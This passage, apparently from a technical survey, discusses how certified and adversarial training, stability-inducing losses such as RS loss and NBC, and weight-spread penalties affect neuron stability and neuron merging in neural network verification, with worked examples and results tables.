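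For certified networks, IBP's ranges give an upper limit on the share of unstable neurons. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.97% to 1.26% of neurons were unstable after IBP training, and 1.53% to 3.42% after MTL-IBP. The ranges are much less useful for adversarially trained networks. With a tightness of 0.001, IBP's output range is a thousand times too wide, and many stable neurons will look unstable. Exact reduction of an adversarially trained network therefore needs a tighter bounding method, such as CROWN.

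### Robust networks and removable neurons

Zhong and colleagues tested exact reduction on twelve networks, which the table groups by the training method they list for each. DiffAI is certified training with interval bounds, and "mixed" training combines adversarial and certified losses. The speed-up is for α,β-CROWN on queries that it settled both with and without the reduction.

| Training | Networks | Original neurons | Neurons left | Speed-up |
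|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1,536 to 16,634 | 9% to 65% | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| PGD | 1 | 62,464 | 10% | 1.3 |
| DiffAI | 2 | 48,064 and 71,650 | 7% and 10% | 1.7 |
| Mixed | 2 | 55,460 and 286,820 | 4% and 3% | 2.5 |

The robustly trained networks kept 3% to 10% of their neurons. Of the seven others, five kept about 39% or more, and two kept 13% and 9%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because every robustly trained network was also much larger than every network without a defence, and the data sets, architectures and radii differed too. The ranges for the number of neurons left overlap, at 2,395 to 7,207 in the robust networks and 567 to 7,607 in the others.

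The labels may also be unreliable. C_WideKW is marked as undefended and shrank by 91%, but "KW" commonly stands for Kolter and Wong, who developed an early form of certified training. If that network was robustly trained, the contrast between the groups would be stronger.

Removing most of a network's neurons doesn't necessarily save much verification time. The same network lost 91% of its neurons, but α,β-CROWN still had to split the unstable ones and became only 1.14 times as fast. The speedup was the same for another network without a defence, which was more than twice as large and lost 87% of its neurons.

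The shares of unstable neurons in *CTBENCH* can be used to predict roughly how much exact reduction would shrink certified networks. Suppose a network has six hidden layers of 10,000 neurons and ten outputs, and 1.26% of each layer is unstable. Working backwards from the outputs, exact reduction leaves each layer with its 126 unstable neurons plus at most one linear neuron for each neuron in the layer after it. The layers therefore shrink to 136, 262, 388, 514, 640 and 766 neurons. Together these are 2,706 of the original 60,000 neurons, or 4.5%, which is several times the share of unstable neurons. If 3.42% of each layer is unstable, 12% of the neurons remain. These figures are in the same range as Zhong and colleagues' results for robust networks, although *CTBENCH* did not run a reduction.

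The number of neurons that certified training switches off also depends on the method. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP was more accurate than IBP but left fewer neurons active on the original images. At radius 0.3, it left more active. Standard training on MNIST left 43% of the neurons active for a typical image. On CIFAR-10, no certified method kept more neurons active at the larger radius.

### Does robustness use up the spare neurons?

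Robust networks should arguably contain less redundancy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that small networks trained against a strong attack could fail to learn anything meaningful, and that networks with more capacity fitted the adversarial examples better. If robustness takes more neurons than plain accuracy does, a network of a given width has fewer redundant neurons when it is trained to be robust.

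The theory of IBP supports this for certified training. Suppose images have 784 pixels but vary along only ten directions, so that ten neurons are enough to reproduce every image exactly. Mao and colleagues found that, for randomly chosen directions, IBP multiplies the input radius by about 0.64 times the number of neurons in such a bottleneck, or 6.4 here. Even the smallest correct box is about 2.5 times as wide as the input box. With 784 neurons, the network could pass every pixel on unchanged and the ranges wouldn't grow. So neurons that are redundant for reproducing the images can still help to keep the bounds tight.

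The measured gains from extra capacity are modest. Mao and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the width of a seven-layer network in nine comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy rose in eight of them, by at most 1.2 points, and fell slightly in the other. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that extra capacity brings real robustness. Its wider networks were better at resisting attacks based on the loss gradient, but no better at resisting the CW attack, which solves a separate optimization problem to find an altered input.

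A network can also need more neurons overall and still have more removable neurons in each query. In a layer of 100 neurons, for example, each neuron might be unstable for a different 1% of the images and always on or always off for the rest. Pruning might be unable to remove any of them without harming some images. But for any single image only one neuron is unstable, and exact reduction can deal with the other 99. Adding robustness may therefore leave less redundancy over the whole data set but more over the small region of one query.

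### Robust networks and merging

*CTBENCH* and Zhong and colleagues' experiments don't show whether neurons merge better after robust training. They measured stability and exact reduction, and a layer can do well on both while its neurons merge badly. For example, in y = ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) with inputs between 0 and 1, both neurons are always on, so one linear neuron, x₁ + x₂ + 2, replaces them exactly, and the largest output is 4. The inc rule instead merges them into 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), whose largest output is 6.

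The IBP loss narrows ranges but does not directly make the incoming weights of two neurons close or proportional. It could still improve merging indirectly by making the signs consistent and switching off neurons in the preceding layer. If only a tenth of 10,000 inputs can be nonzero, the error from merging two unrelated neurons falls from 56 to 18 times the normal variation of their sums, which is still far too much for most proofs.

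A tool would also find little left to merge in such a network after removing the stable neurons. In the example with six layers of 10,000 neurons, 756 unstable neurons remain, along with 1,950 that only carry linear functions forward. Merging could reduce the number of cases to split, but there are already few, and every merge uses up some of the margin.

Adversarially trained networks offer more room for merging, because many of their neurons remain unstable and verification is often slow. They are also harder to merge well, because their very low tightness means that large contributions of opposite sign cancel, and merging loses that cancellation. A fair test would run the same merging tool on networks of one architecture after standard, adversarial and certified training. Stable neurons would be removed from all three first, so that a better size ratio could not come from stability alone.

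## Training networks so that abstraction works on them

Adversarial and certified training aim at robustness and make verification easier as a by-product. Several research groups have trained networks specifically to be easier to verify. Most of them try to make more neurons stable, because each unstable neuron can double the number of cases a verifier has to consider. They tested their networks with branch-and-bound or mixed-integer verifiers, not with tools that merge neurons, so one has to infer the benefit to merging from what the training changes.

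### A loss that rewards stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the training loss for every ReLU neuron. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the sum that enters the neuron, the term is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The total is the RS loss, short for ReLU stability. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so a neuron's term is near 1 if its range is wide on both sides of zero and near −1 if its range lies well to one side of zero. If the range from l to u has centre c and radius r, then l·u = c² − r². Training can therefore lower the term by moving the centre away from zero in either direction or by narrowing the range.

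The neuron v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.6) from the interval bounds example shows how this works. Changing only its bias gives these values at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and radius 0.1.

| Bias | Range of the sum | l·u | RS term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 to 0 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.72 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.82 |

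Training with RS loss pushes the neuron towards always on from a bias of 0.6, and would push it towards always off from a bias of 0.4. Interval training, by contrast, tends to switch neurons off. RS loss pushes hardest at l·u = −1 and more weakly on either side. For a neuron whose sum ranges from −2 to 2, the slope of the loss is only about a hundredth of its maximum, so RS loss mostly affects neurons that are already close to stable.

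The bounds l and u depend on the radius used in training. With a bias of 0.8, v₁ is just stable at radius 0.1 and stays stable at any smaller radius. At radius 0.2, its sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.9, so it is unstable again.

Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds with interval arithmetic, which never misses an unstable neuron but labels some stable ones as unstable. In the third layer of their MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by up to 128.5%. An improved version cancels matching terms from neurons that are always on. It reduced the overestimate to at most 36.8% but takes more memory and training time.

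Xiao and colleagues also added simpler steps to the training, one at a time. The table gives the results for MNIST at radius 0.1.

| Training, each row adding one step | Accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Seconds to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 |
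| ReLUs that rarely switch replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 |
| RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 |

The first row comes from 100 images with a time limit of one hour each, and the other rows come from 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes each. A timeout counts as the full time limit. The fourth step replaces a ReLU with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with a linear function if it is off for fewer than 10%. Setting small weights to zero halved the solving time, although the number of unstable neurons hardly changed, because the solver had fewer terms to handle.

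RS loss made verification 4 to 13 times as fast on MNIST and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A larger coefficient on the loss made verification 65 times as fast and lowered accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10, verification was 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast. At radius 8/255, the share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Attacks and counterexamples showed that at most 31.3% of the images could be robust without RS loss and at most 22.7% with it, so the network probably became less robust even though it was easier to verify.

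### Comparing activations instead of computing bounds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid bounds altogether. They call a neuron consistent between an image x and an altered copy x′ if its sum has the same sign for both. A count of consistent neurons jumps from one whole number to the next and gives training no slope to follow, so they replace it with a smooth measure. Let vᵢ and vᵢ′ list the sums in hidden layer i for x and x′. Then

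NBC(x, x′) = Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′)/2^rᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and rᵢ is the layer's rank by size, starting at 1 for the smallest, so small layers count most. KL measures how much the two output distributions differ. Training searches for the altered copy x′ as adversarial training does, except that its ten small steps lower NBC instead of raising the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on x minus β · NBC(x, x′), where β sets how strongly low NBC is penalized.

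The cosine is a rough measure of consistency. If two neurons have the sums (10, 0.1) for the image and (10, −0.1) for the copy, the cosine is 0.9998 although one neuron has switched. If the sums go from (1, 1) to (3, 0.1), the cosine is 0.73 although neither neuron has switched. The penalty therefore limits changes in the overall pattern of a layer, but it can have little effect on weakly activated neurons, which are the most likely to switch.

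Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared NBC with RS loss and with Madry and TRADES adversarial training. For each of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, they used three mostly convolutional networks with 0.16 to 2.5 million parameters. α,β-CROWN checked 1,000 MNIST images per network and radius, with a limit of 120 seconds. Judging by their layer sizes, M1 and M2 each have about 4,800 hidden neurons and M3 has about 48,000. Each table cell gives the best result among the other three methods, then NBC's result.

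| Network | Radius | Stable neurons | Properties proved | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.1 | 84.7% / 84.7% | 96.6% / 97.2% | 3.6 / 3.0 |
| M1 | 0.2 | 65.7% / 64.5% | 89.5% / 92.2% | 12.8 / 7.3 |
| M1 | 0.3 | 40.7% / 47.8% | 35.5% / 60.1% | 64.3 / 47.8 |
| M2 | 0.1 | 81.5% / 86.6% | 96.9% / 97.0% | 3.6 / 3.2 |
| M2 | 0.2 | 66.1% / 68.0% | 85.6% / 91.8% | 20.8 / 8.7 |
| M2 | 0.3 | 37.2% / 53.9% | 13.3% / 47.4% | 84.5 / 63.5 |
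| M3 | 0.1 | 78.4% / 92.1% | 94.5% / 96.6% | 9.2 / 4.0 |
| M3 | 0.2 | 17.2% / 68.7% | 2.3% / 46.3% | 111.8 / 68.4 |
| M3 | 0.3 | 0.1% / 52.5% | 0% / 0% | 106.6 / 107.7 |

The paper claims a speed-up of up to 450% without saying which comparison produced it. The number matches the result for M2 at radius 0.2, where the average time was 39.1 seconds with RS loss and 8.7 seconds with NBC, a factor of 4.5. On MNIST, NBC was never more than 2.4 times as fast as the fastest of the other methods.

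The last row of the table shows that the percentage of stable neurons is a limited measure of how easy a network is to verify. More than half of M3's neurons were stable, but about 23,000 were not, and α,β-CROWN proved nothing.

Accuracy on MNIST was 98.8% to 99.0% with NBC, about the same as with the other methods. The paper's claim that NBC preserves accuracy holds less well on the other datasets. On the largest FashionMNIST network, NBC reached 81.6% and the others 86.2% to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, with default settings, NBC was the least accurate method on all three networks, by 4 to 15 points. NBC did better in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment that matched the methods for accuracy. On the smallest network, with both methods at 75.0% accuracy, α,β-CROWN proved 33.0% of the properties after NBC training and 1.5% after training with RS loss.

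Liu, Zhao and colleagues say that their networks stay easy to verify when the radius changes, whereas RS loss depends on bounds that change with the radius. But NBC also draws its altered copies from a region of fixed radius, and all their checks used the training radius or a smaller one, so their results do not cover larger radii.

Combining the methods worked best on M3. After 200 epochs with RS loss and 200 with both methods, α,β-CROWN proved 88.5% of the properties at radius 0.2 and 38.9% at radius 0.3, while accuracy fell by half a point. On the smaller networks, the same combination lowered accuracy by about three points.

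### Shifting biases, removing neurons and zeroing weights

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) proposes two other methods, which change particular neurons in a network. Bias shaping picks the unstable neurons whose ranges need the smallest shift to lie on one side of zero, and shifts their biases. Stable pruning ranks neurons in the same way but deletes them, and relies on further training to make up for the deletions. In the paper's example, it deletes a neuron whose sum ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, although that neuron is nearly always on.

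A neuron has the same bias for every image, which limits what bias shaping can do. Raising the bias of v₁ from 0.6 to 0.8 makes the neuron stable around the image (0.5, 0.5). But it makes the neuron unstable around the image (0.2, 0.6), where the range of its sum shifts from [−0.7, −0.1] to [−0.5, 0.1].

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues tested bias shaping, stable pruning and RS loss with six ways of estimating which neurons are stable, and ran three verifiers on the networks. In the best cases, the verifiers solved five times as many problems or ran 14 times as fast, and the networks lost no test accuracy.

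A network can also be made sparse after training. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reported that setting tiny weights to zero in a robust network with one hidden layer greatly lowered the provable upper limit on its error under attack. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) instead use optimization to search, one layer at a time, for the fewest nonzero weights and biases that keep the network accurate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues object that this method solves mixed-integer programs, which takes a lot of computation and may not scale to large networks. They also describe linearity grafting, which replaces unstable ReLUs with linear functions. According to Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, a verifier needs adapting before it can benefit from grafting.

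### What these methods give to merging

Training most clearly benefits the exact removal of stable neurons. Xiao and colleagues' small MNIST network has 4,804 hidden neurons, calculated from its layer sizes, and ten outputs. If each layer has its average number of unstable neurons and exact removal starts at the last hidden layer, at most 557 neurons (12%) would remain for a typical image without RS loss, and at most 225 (5%) with it.

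Merging could then reduce the 225 neurons further, but it would save little time because the solver already needs only half a second. Merging could save more on a network such as M3 at radius 0.3, which has 23,000 unstable neurons. But RS loss, NBC and bias shaping contain no term that compares one neuron's weights with another's, so there is no direct reason to expect that training with them would produce neurons that merge well.

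Replacing neurons with intervals should gain more than merging, because both RS loss and NBC reward neurons that vary little around an image.

Sparse weights somewhat reduce the error that merging introduces. If two neurons each have k nonzero weights of size 1/√k, with random signs and on different connections, merging them raises each neuron's sum by √k on average when all inputs are 1. That is 2.2 for five nonzero weights, compared with 5.6 for two unrelated neurons with 100 normally distributed weights. In both cases a neuron's sum normally varies by about 1, so the merge is still far too coarse. Setting tiny weights to zero can also avoid some sign splits.

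### A penalty on the spread within a group

A more direct approach is to train the neurons of a group to have similar incoming weights. The bound on the merge error supplies a suitable penalty. For a group of inc neurons with outgoing weights aᵢ and incoming weights wᵢₚ, and preceding values of at most Xₚ, let

R = Σᵢ Σₚ aᵢ(maxⱼ wⱼₚ − wᵢₚ)Xₚ.

Training would then minimize the ordinary loss plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on the incoming weights alone could easily be lowered without reducing the merge error. For example, dividing all incoming weights in the group by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weights by 10 cuts the spread of the incoming weights to a tenth but leaves both the function and the merge error unchanged. This rescaling does not change R.

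Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂).

Both neurons are inc. After training moves them towards each other by t, their incoming weights are (2 − t, −1 + t) and (−1 + t, 2 − t). The merged neuron has incoming weights (2 − t, 2 − t) and outgoing weight 2.

| t | Weights of the two neurons | Original output at (1, 0) | Largest original output | Largest merged output | R |
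|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, R equals the largest merge error. Between t = 0 and t = 1, each reduction in the error changes what the original network computes. Between t = 1 and t = 1.5, the original network keeps computing x₁ + x₂, so the penalty removes the last 2 units of error without changing the function.

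Networks with the same function can also differ in how stable their neurons are. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* introduces ReluSplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the network's function.

Suppose that the data require an output of 2 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), that training minimizes the squared error, and that it can adjust only t. Up to t = 1 the total loss is

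2t² + λ(6 − 4t),

and beyond that point the squared error stays at 2. For λ below 1, training that starts from t = 0 stops at t = λ. With λ = 0.25, the merge error falls only from 6 to 5, and the output at (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1.75. With λ above 1, training passes t = 1 and continues to 1.5. The neurons become identical, the merge error disappears, and the network outputs 1 at two points where the data call for 2. A penalty of this kind can therefore do little for a while and then collapse a group at once.

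In a real network, one would also have to choose which neurons to group. All neurons in a group need the same label, and labels can change during training when weights change sign. Neurons with proportional weights need to be rescaled before they are compared, or the penalty will push apart pairs that already merge without error.

The published experiments with CEGAR-NN, NARv and ARVerifier used networks that others had trained, so they did not test such a penalty. Weight decay has a related effect, but that effect can take far longer to appear than the network takes to fit the data, as in the small network described earlier.

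### Tied weights, fixed signs and small initial weights

Tying makes neurons share incoming weights from the start of training. If they share all of these weights and the bias, the neurons are identical, and a single neuron with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace them exactly. A narrower network can therefore compute the same function, so the tied network's only possible advantage is in how it trains.

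Convolutional networks already tie weights, but this does not help merging in the same way, because the tied weights apply to different inputs. For example, if two neurons share the weights 1 and 2 and read neighbouring pairs of three values, their full lists of incoming weights are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The inc merge gives (1, 2, 2), which raises each neuron's sum from 3 to 5 when the inputs are all 1.

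Constraining the signs of weights during training would prevent splitting from adding neurons. A developer could fix the inc and dec labels in advance and set a weight to zero whenever a training step gives it a sign that conflicts with those labels. On ACAS Xu, this would let a tool start merging from 300 hidden neurons instead of 550.

Training with sign constraints is feasible, since developers of monotone networks have trained with stricter ones. This training has not been shown to help merging, because the merge tools were tested on networks with unconstrained signs. The approach also suits a network that outputs a single score much better than a classifier with ten classes.

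Small initial weights have also been tested, but the condensation experiment described earlier did not measure the error of a sound merge. Training could combine small initial weights, which would form the groups, with the spread penalty, which would tighten them.

### Training with the abstract network in the loop

The spread penalty treats every unit of merge error as a cost, but a proof can tolerate error up to the threshold. Training on the abstract network itself would take this into account. One step could look like this:

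1. Put neurons with the same label into groups and merge each group to obtain N′.
2. Search the region around a training image for the input on which N′ gives the highest output.
3. Add to the ordinary loss of N a penalty on the amount by which that output exceeds the threshold c.
4. Adjust the weights of N. The penalty acts mainly through the neuron that supplies the largest incoming weight on each connection.

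In the two-neuron example with the property y ≤ 3, the merged network's largest output is 8 − 4t, so the penalty reaches zero at t = 1.25. At that point the neurons still differ by 0.5 on each connection, but the merged network is already enough to prove the property. The search in the second step gives no guarantee, but that matters little in training because a verifier checks the finished network.

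RS loss and interval training already compute bounds inside the training loop, which shows that the general idea works. But they keep every neuron, and CEGAR-NN, NARv and ARVerifier merge neurons only after training. The main obstacle for classifiers is again the labels. Ten classes form 45 pairs, each with its own labels, and training would have to make one set of weights suit all the resulting abstract networks.

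### Fixed radii, fixed properties and networks that already exist

RS loss and NBC prepare a network for verification on small regions around images like those in the training set. They may help little with verifying the ACAS Xu safety properties, which cover wide ranges of distances and speeds, because a neuron that is stable around each data point can still switch between active and inactive somewhere in a large region.

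The spread penalty, by contrast, helps at any radius, because the inc and dec rule holds for all non-negative values from the preceding layer. But the inc and dec labels, and so the groups, depend on which output the property concerns. A stability loss is therefore better for a developer who doesn't know the properties in advance.

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, object that methods that change a network to make its neurons stable do not verify the original network. The objection is strong for networks already in use, because the proof would cover a replacement that needs its own testing and approval. It is weak if the developer plans for verification before training, because the network put into use is then the one trained to be easy to verify.

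Some of the benefit of training for stability is available without retraining. Each time Duong and colleagues' verifier, VeriStable, splits a case, it looks for neurons that have become stable within the smaller region and does not split them again. Together with parallel search and restarts, this let it solve 12 times as many problems as its predecessor, NeuralSAT. Better search of this kind reduces the added benefit of training for stability.

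### Why not train a smaller network?

If a spread penalty makes a group of neurons identical, the network is equivalent to a narrower one, so it may be simpler to train the narrower network from the start.

Xiao and colleagues directly compared small and large networks, using the same adversarial training, RS loss and plain interval bounds for both. Judging by the layer sizes, the large network has about ten times as many hidden neurons. The times include building the mixed-integer program, and each cell gives the small network's figure first.

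| Data and radius | Accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% / 98.95% | 94.32% / 95.60% | 158 / 120 | 6 / 157 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.08% / 98.21% | 85.54% / 89.10% | 217 / 133 | 13 / 174 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.06% / 97.54% | 76.70% / 59.60% | 179 / 251 | 10 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 57.83% / 61.41% | 44.44% / 41.40% | 170 / 197 | 53 / 366 |
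| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.19% / 42.81% | 18.90% / 19.80% | 278 / 247 | 57 / 422 |

The large networks were more accurate in four of the five settings and had more proofs in three. In those three they also had fewer unstable neurons, so a network with ten times as many neurons can have fewer cases to split. But verifying them took 7 to 27 times as long in total, mostly because the verifier computed tight bounds for every neuron before solving. Current verifiers do this step much faster on graphics processors. The results for the large networks cover only the first 1,000 images, compared with 10,000 for the small ones.

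In the newer experiments with NBC and α,β-CROWN, small networks did better on MNIST. At radius 0.2, 92.2% of M1's properties were proved, compared with 46.3% for the larger M3, which was only 0.2 points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the extra size does improve accuracy, as these NBC results at radius 2/255 show.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 165,000 | 69.0% | 46.0% |
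| C1 | 165,000 | 75.0% | 33.0% |
| C2 | 338,000 | 74.0% | 45.5% |
| C2 | 338,000 | 79.3% | 12.0% |
| C3 | 2,467,000 | 77.0% | 25.6% |
| C3 | 2,467,000 | 83.3% | 1.0% |

Doubling the size from C1 to C2 raised accuracy by five points and lost almost no proofs. C3 did no better than C2 at the accuracies both could reach. Linear interpolation between C2's two results gives about 27% at 77% accuracy, close to C3's 25.6%. Each figure comes from only 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

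A wide network may be the better starting point even when the goal is a small one. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains a smaller one that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. Finding the smaller network requires repeatedly pruning the large one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their networks stay accurate under heavy regularization because most networks have more parameters than they need.

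Training for abstraction would therefore have to do better than training a small network directly. To test this, one would train the wide network with the spread penalty, record the size of its abstract network when each query is settled, and then train an ordinary network of that size with the same attention to stability. If the small network is as accurate and yields as many proofs, the wide one offers no advantage. The wide network is most likely to do better where different images need different neurons, so that no single small network works for all of them.
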